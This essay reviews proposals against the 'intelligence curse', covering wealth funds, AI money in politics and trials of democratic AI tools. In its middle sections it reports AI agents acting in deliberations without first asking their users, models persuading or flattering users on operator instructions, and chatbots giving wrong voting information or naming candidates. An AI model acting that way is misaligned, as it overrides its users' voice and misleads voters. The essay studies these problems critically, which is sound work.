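The Norwegian people own the fund, and the government and parliament represent them. The finance ministry sets the rules and an arm of the central bank invests the money, as Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) explains. The fund doesn't pay citizens directly. Its money supports the national budget, so what citizens receive depends on what parliament decides to spend it on. The fund invests only abroad, to keep the Norwegian economy from overheating. By contrast, if an American fund bought stakes in American AI companies, the government would profit from the companies it was supposed to regulate.

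Norway's fund would also be hard to match in a country as large as the United States. Norway has about 5.6 million people, so the fund comes to roughly $410,000 each. If it paid out 3% a year, the return that Norway's budget rule assumes, each person would get about $12,300. To pay the same to some 340 million Americans, a fund would need about $140 trillion. Norway's fund holds 1.5% of the world's listed companies, and its shares are worth about $1.7 trillion, which implies that all listed companies together are worth about $110 trillion, less than the American fund would need. A fund could pay a living income only if AI made companies far more valuable and the public acquired its stake before that happened.

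Alaska pays its residents directly. Since 1976, its constitution has required at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into a permanent fund, and has forbidden the legislature to spend the principal. An ordinary law provides for a yearly dividend from the earnings. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected politicians' request to spend some of the earnings on government. After oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, leaving $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that dividends need an annual appropriation like any other spending. Legislators have set the amount politically ever since, and in 2025 it was $1,000.

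The constitutionally protected principal has survived but the dividend formula has not, which suggests that a fixed percentage needs constitutional protection too. Alaskans lost half of their dividend even though they lived in a working democracy that still needed their labour. They kept the other half despite the state's large budget deficit and lack of a personal income tax, probably because politicians were afraid to abolish a payment that every voter receives.

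In October 2025, Anthropic included national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policies that governments might consider if automation is rapid. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a different source of money, a tax on AI use measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process. Using the example of rentier states, it argues that governments must pass the tax before they lose all incentive to care for citizens. The paper overstates that example by counting Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty. The tax would also need a rule about who receives the money, because a state that replaced income tax with it would depend on AI as an oil state depends on oil.

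### Can voters override money?

All these schemes need legislation that wealthy companies may oppose. Drago and Laine believe that a stable, effective democracy can pass it anyway. The 2026 American midterm elections were an early test of that belief, because AI companies and investors put large sums into them. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

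Since AI money went to both sides, a politician who offended one group could hope for help from another. That leaves voters more influence than they would have if the industry were united. The division may not last. Companies that disagree about safety rules could easily agree to oppose a tax on all of them, and a wealth fund or dividend would probably need such a tax.

Political donations help people get access to politicians. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. When the request mentioned that the supporters were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend. The experiment didn't test whether donations change votes on bills, but a politician who mostly meets donors will know donors' problems best.

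Drago and Laine call for campaign finance reform without saying which kind. Two studies suggest what limits can do by comparing otherwise similar towns with sharply different rules. In Colombia, Saad Gulzar, Miguel Rueda and Nelson Ruiz found that looser contribution limits led to more and larger public contracts for the winning candidate's donors. In Brazil, Eric Avis and colleagues found that stricter spending limits attracted a larger and less wealthy pool of candidates and made it harder for mayors to win re-election. They found no measurable short-run improvement in health or education.

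Limits therefore seem to reduce favours to donors and open up elections, which is worthwhile, but nobody has shown that they make governments spend more on ordinary people. The strongest limits are also unconstitutional in the United States, where the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending in 1976 and allowed unlimited independent spending by companies in 2010. Congress can require more disclosure or offer public funding, but stopping a group like Leading the Future would require a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Court.

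### The warning sign in tax revenue

Drago and Laine see a warning sign if a government's revenue comes to resemble an oil state's. As benchmarks, they use the share of government revenue that comes from natural resources in Norway (about 30%), Congo (about a third) and Saudi Arabia (75%). Corporate taxes supply a far smaller share in the average OECD country.

So far, American federal revenue has moved the other way, with corporate income tax falling from about 11% of the total in fiscal year 2024 to about 9% in 2025. Taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls supplied more than 80%. The corporate share fell partly because a law passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. A company that spends heavily on AI chips can therefore pay less tax while it is automating, so revenue data would give only a late warning of a shift toward reliance on corporate tax.

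A shift in government revenue from income tax to corporate tax might not appear as a warning sign if AI companies lobby successfully for low taxes. Wages and income tax revenue would shrink, but corporate tax revenue would not grow to make up the loss, so the government would be short of money without resembling an oil state. The sign can also give a false alarm, since Norway is a stable democracy that gets much of its revenue from taxing oil companies.

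Labour's share of income is a more direct measure, because it falls when money moves from workers to owners, regardless of tax law. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for American nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Most of the decline came before AI could do much work, so the low figure is not itself evidence of the curse. A further rapid fall, without a matching rise in corporate tax, would be a stronger warning than the one Drago and Laine chose.

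## Trials of the proposed tools and of citizens' assemblies

Most of the tools that Drago and Laine listed in 2025 now exist in some form, and researchers, companies or governments have tried several of them on real people. But the proposal needs more than working tools, because officials who no longer need citizens can ignore the tools' output. A tool owned by a company or a ministry could even increase its owner's power.

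### Digital advocates

A digital advocate uses a language model to predict what a person would say about something new, based on their interviews, survey answers or past choices. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this with volunteers from Brazil's 2022 presidential election who had chosen between pairs of policies drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained six models on some of the choices and had them predict the rest. The models generally beat a rule which assumed that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's. They had therefore learned something beyond party, although that rule is easy to beat.

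Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two models the profiles of nearly 11,000 American voters and asked how each had voted for president. About 85% of the predictions were right, but the predicted vote shares of some demographic groups were wrong by 10 percentage points or more. Suppose a model gets 150 out of 1,000 votes wrong. The errors cancel out if they are split evenly between the two parties, but if 125 favour the Democrats and only 25 favour the Republicans, the predicted Democratic share is 10 points too high.

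Asking the model several times doesn't help, because it repeats the same mistake. Telling it to be fair could double a group's error. Removing gender from the profiles cut the largest gender error by 42% in one model and 22% in the other, which suggests that the models relied on stereotypes. But removing race raised the average group error by over 40%. A politician who relied on such advocates could get a distorted picture of a group even if the system was right about most people in it.

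These predictions may also reflect the average person more than the individual. According to *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models used to reproduce a person's answers to personality questionnaires often stay close to the population average. Their average error is low because most people are near the average, but they predict poorly for people with unusual views. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares the correlation between people's answers and their models' answers to the weak correlation between height and intelligence.

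Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built the fullest deployment so far, a public website, and studied it in *Habermolt*. Each user's agent interviews the user, keeps notes, and then joins online deliberations without asking first. It writes an opinion, can propose a joint statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations.

The agents' opinions were too alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions in the same deliberation had an average similarity of 0.745 when agents wrote them from their notes, and 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Users could correct anything their agent had written, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion.

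Habermolt's deliberations decide nothing, so a user loses little if their agent misrepresents their views. If a legislature acted on opinions stated by agents, it could easily mistake users' silence for consent.

### Gathering opinions and finding agreement

Talk to the City uses a language model to pick out the separate arguments in thousands of comments from the public and group the similar ones. It then draws a map on which similar arguments lie close together. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes its use in the Recursive Public project, which built on a Taiwanese scheme for public consultation. In *Talk to the City*, nishio records applying the tool in May 2024 to comments that the Japanese government had collected on AI and copyright.

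The Tokyo Metropolitan Government, a very large administration, has gone further by using a similar AI method, known as Broad Listening, to develop its long-term plan, the Tokyo 2050 Strategy. But the city asked the questions and chose which answers to act on, so residents were heard better but had no way to make the city act on what they said.

AI can also help people agree. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published a controlled study of Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Small groups of British participants privately wrote down their views on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each participant would rank them, and presented the one with the broadest predicted support. The participants criticized this draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, who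 were not professionals, 56% of the time.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pushed towards a view. The outcome, however, was a paragraph of text, and Low and colleagues found a trade-off in such paragraphs between practical usefulness and wide acceptance. They compared ten ways of producing a joint statement and had two AI judges score the results. The method whose statements the agents were most likely to recognize as their own averaged 2.2 out of 5 for practical usefulness from one judge and 1.5 from the other. A more specific statement scored higher on usefulness, but fewer agents recognized it as their own, and a statement vague enough for everyone to accept does very little to constrain politicians.

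### Proving that a user is human

Any system that counts opinions has to verify that they come from different people. When the American telecoms regulator asked for comments on net neutrality in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student generated 7.7 million.

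World tries to prevent this with a device that photographs a person's irises and turns the image into a code. If the code doesn't match anyone already registered, the person gets a credential on their phone. They can then prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing which one.

Regulators have objected mainly to how World obtains and keeps the data. Spain ordered it to stop collecting scans in March 2024. That December, the Bavarian authority, which leads the case for the European Union, told it to let people delete their iris codes. In January 2025, Brazil banned it from paying people for scans, on the ground that someone who needs the money can't consent freely. Kenya's High Court ordered it to destroy the data it had gathered there. A credential with a different design could probably meet these objections.

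The harder problem is control, because whoever issues a proof-of-personhood credential can decide who counts as a person. World's credential is issued by a company that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. A government could issue credentials instead, but citizens would then need its permission to complain about it. Proof of personhood also doesn't give citizens a say by itself, since it only protects other tools from fraud.

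### Watching officials

Page (2026) gives a more promising example in *AI and democracy*. In 2016, Brazilian activists started Operação Serenata de Amor, a project to check the expenses of members of Congress. Their software, Rosie, looked for suspicious claims, such as meals at implausible prices, and published them for anyone to examine. Early in 2017, the activists sent the lower house 629 complaints about 216 members.

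Citizens controlled Rosie, and politicians could not stop it from publishing its findings. Those findings gave citizens leverage, because an embarrassing expense claim can cost a politician votes. But the activists could not order anyone to repay money, and Rosie worked only because the lower house published its expenses. The lobbying tracker that Drago and Laine want would need disclosure laws at least as strong, and the politicians it tracked would have to keep those laws in force.

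The proposed AI auditor is meant to solve this by examining records that stay secret. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tested parts of this method in pilots with LinkedIn and Dailymotion, in which outside researchers studied recommendation algorithms without seeing users' private data. People designed those audits and judged the results. An AI that inspects a government's secret files and gives a verdict that both the government and its critics accept is still a proposal, so nobody can yet rely on one to check military AI.

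### AI as a neutral adviser

Drago and Laine describe language models as something like a "point-of-view from nowhere". The evidence on political slant is mixed. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviews early studies in which models had to pick answers from a list. Models trained to avoid toxic output tended to choose progressive and libertarian answers. In ordinary conversation, they usually gave balanced replies and declined to take sides.

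Slant can also come from a model's sources. Andy Hall, a political economist, reports in *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026) that models told left-wing voters in Japan to support the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but little from established newspapers or other parties. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it means that a party or company could gain influence over AI advisers just by publishing a lot of accessible text.

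A model can also argue for a side if its operator wants it to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation with a model. Talking to GPT-4o was 41%, or 2.94 percentage points, more persuasive than reading a message it had written, which implies a shift of about 10 points from a conversation and 7 from a message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The research had nearly 77,000 participants, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

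In trials, people learned roughly as much about politics from a chatbot as from a search engine. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants as evidence that AI could make citizens harder to manipulate. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) describe this experiment, a series of trials in Britain, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In the main trial, 1,147 people researched topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount, and the chatbot users finished 6% to 10% faster. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, also found little difference between ChatGPT and Google in two American experiments.

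The remaining 1,711 participants in the British trials used GPT-4o, which in some cases had instructions to persuade or flatter them. These instructions made no measurable difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the persuasion research, because the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The trials are good evidence that chatbots can inform people as well as a search engine does, but weaker evidence that they can't mislead people.

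Chatbots do worse on local facts that change from one election to the next. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on answers from seven AI services before the 2026 American midterms. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline or skip a required step. Error rates varied more by service than by question. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Questions asked in Spanish got no usable answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

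McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the researchers say they got comparable results on the web. NPR also tested five chatbots itself, and four listed candidates to vote for when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

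One advantage of an adviser over a digital advocate is that it informs people who already have a vote, so better advice could change who governs. Bad advice could too, and the companies that run the models are the ones who can change them.

### Community Notes

If a simple majority of raters decided which corrective notes X shows, the larger political camp would win, so Community Notes looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It models each rating roughly as

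rating = μ + u + n + (f × g)

Here μ is the average rating, u is how generous the rater is, f is the rater's viewpoint and g is the note's. The system estimates all of these from past ratings. If only one camp likes a note, the product f × g accounts for its good ratings and n stays low. If both camps like it, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so n rises. X shows the note once n passes about 0.4.

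Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared on a post, but by only about 12% over the post's whole life, because most of a post's spread happens early. Other researchers have put the typical delay before a note appears at around 15 hours. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of the notes people wrote never reached X's users. Notes on the most divisive subjects are presumably the least likely to appear. X began letting AI systems write notes in 2025, which may shorten the delay, though people still rate them.

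Community Notes gives the public a small amount of power. Users can attach a correction to a president's post without permission from the president or X's staff. X publishes the code and data, so outsiders can check the result, but the company can still close the system or change the rule for choosing which notes appear.

### Who owns the agent

Hall deals with ownership more directly than Drago and Laine do in their chapter on democracy. Hall's proposal has three layers: AI that informs voters and governments, AI delegates that act for each citizen, and rules that stop AI companies from controlling both. A delegate might watch school board meetings, file comments on regulations, or apply for benefits that its user never got round to claiming. Claiming benefits is more useful than it sounds, because an agency can be taken to court for refusing a benefit the law guarantees, while a politician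 can ignore an opinion.

Hall's own experiments show that the delegates are still far from ready. Agents that did repetitive, grinding work became more likely to voice Marxist grievances, whatever their users believed. An AI that advised on shareholder votes matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes to the wording of a proposal could reverse its advice. When a group of agents tried to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and achieved almost nothing else.

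Even a reliable delegate would run on a company's model. Hall asks what would happen if a user told it to file a complaint against that company. Drago and Laine would address this with open models and computers that people own. Hall suggests something like a trustee's legal duty to the user, with technical checks that would expose a breach. Companies would also submit to outside reviewers who could halt their work, if their competitors did the same. Hall concedes that companies have little reason to give up power and that pressure from governments, customers and public opinion is currently too weak to make them. Hall's proposal therefore faces the same difficulty as Drago and Laine's.

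### Citizens' assemblies

In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne agrees with Drago and Laine about the danger but objects that they rely on elections and overlook two decades of experiments with sortition, choosing decision-makers by lot. In a citizens' assembly, a random cross-section of the public hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations. Vergne proposes parallel juries on AI safety, the economy and rights, with another jury to settle conflicts between them and AI assistants to explain the evidence.

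One advantage of sortition is that donors have less to offer members chosen by lot, who have no campaigns to pay for and no seats to keep. Vergne also claims that assemblies are fast and get results, citing the French climate convention of 2019–20. Its 150 members produced 149 proposals, and Vergne says more than 60% of them are now policy.

Earlier counts were much lower. In March 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up only about 10% of the proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but immediately rejected three, including a tax on large dividends. The convention's members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its response. Parliament passed a climate law in July 2021. Vergne's figure could be right if it includes later or weakened measures, but it isn't evidence that the assembly got what it asked for. The process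 was also slow, with almost two years between the first meeting and the law.

Ireland shows what makes the difference. Its assembly recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a binding referendum the next year. Lot-drawn citizens framed the question and the whole electorate decided it. (Voters also rejected two amendments in 2024 that came out of a later assembly, although the government had altered the wording.)

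Taiwan has combined sortition with AI. In 2024, its digital ministry sent 200,000 text messages and chose about 450 respondents to discuss fraudulent online advertising. They met on a Stanford online platform with an automated moderator. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that participants in other deliberations on that platform rated the AI's moderation about as highly as a human's. Within months, parliament had required online platforms to verify their advertisers, though the ministry had chosen the subject and wanted to act on it.

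Most citizens' assemblies depend on a government to convene them, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could stop doing so. The German-speaking region of Belgium reduces that risk with a permanent council, chosen by lot, that picks topics for assemblies. The regional parliament can reject the assemblies' recommendations, but it has to debate them and explain any refusal.

Citizens can sometimes force a binding vote by collecting signatures. The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, expects AI to make this much cheaper by drafting laws and finding likely supporters. Cheaper petitions would give ordinary people more leverage than anything on Drago and Laine's list, but wealthy groups could use the same tools and also invent large numbers of fake supporters. Altman fears frequent votes with little deliberation. Oregon has tried a remedy in which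 about two dozen randomly chosen voters study a ballot measure and publish their findings in the official voters' guide. However, the panel has relied on private donations and has not met for every election.
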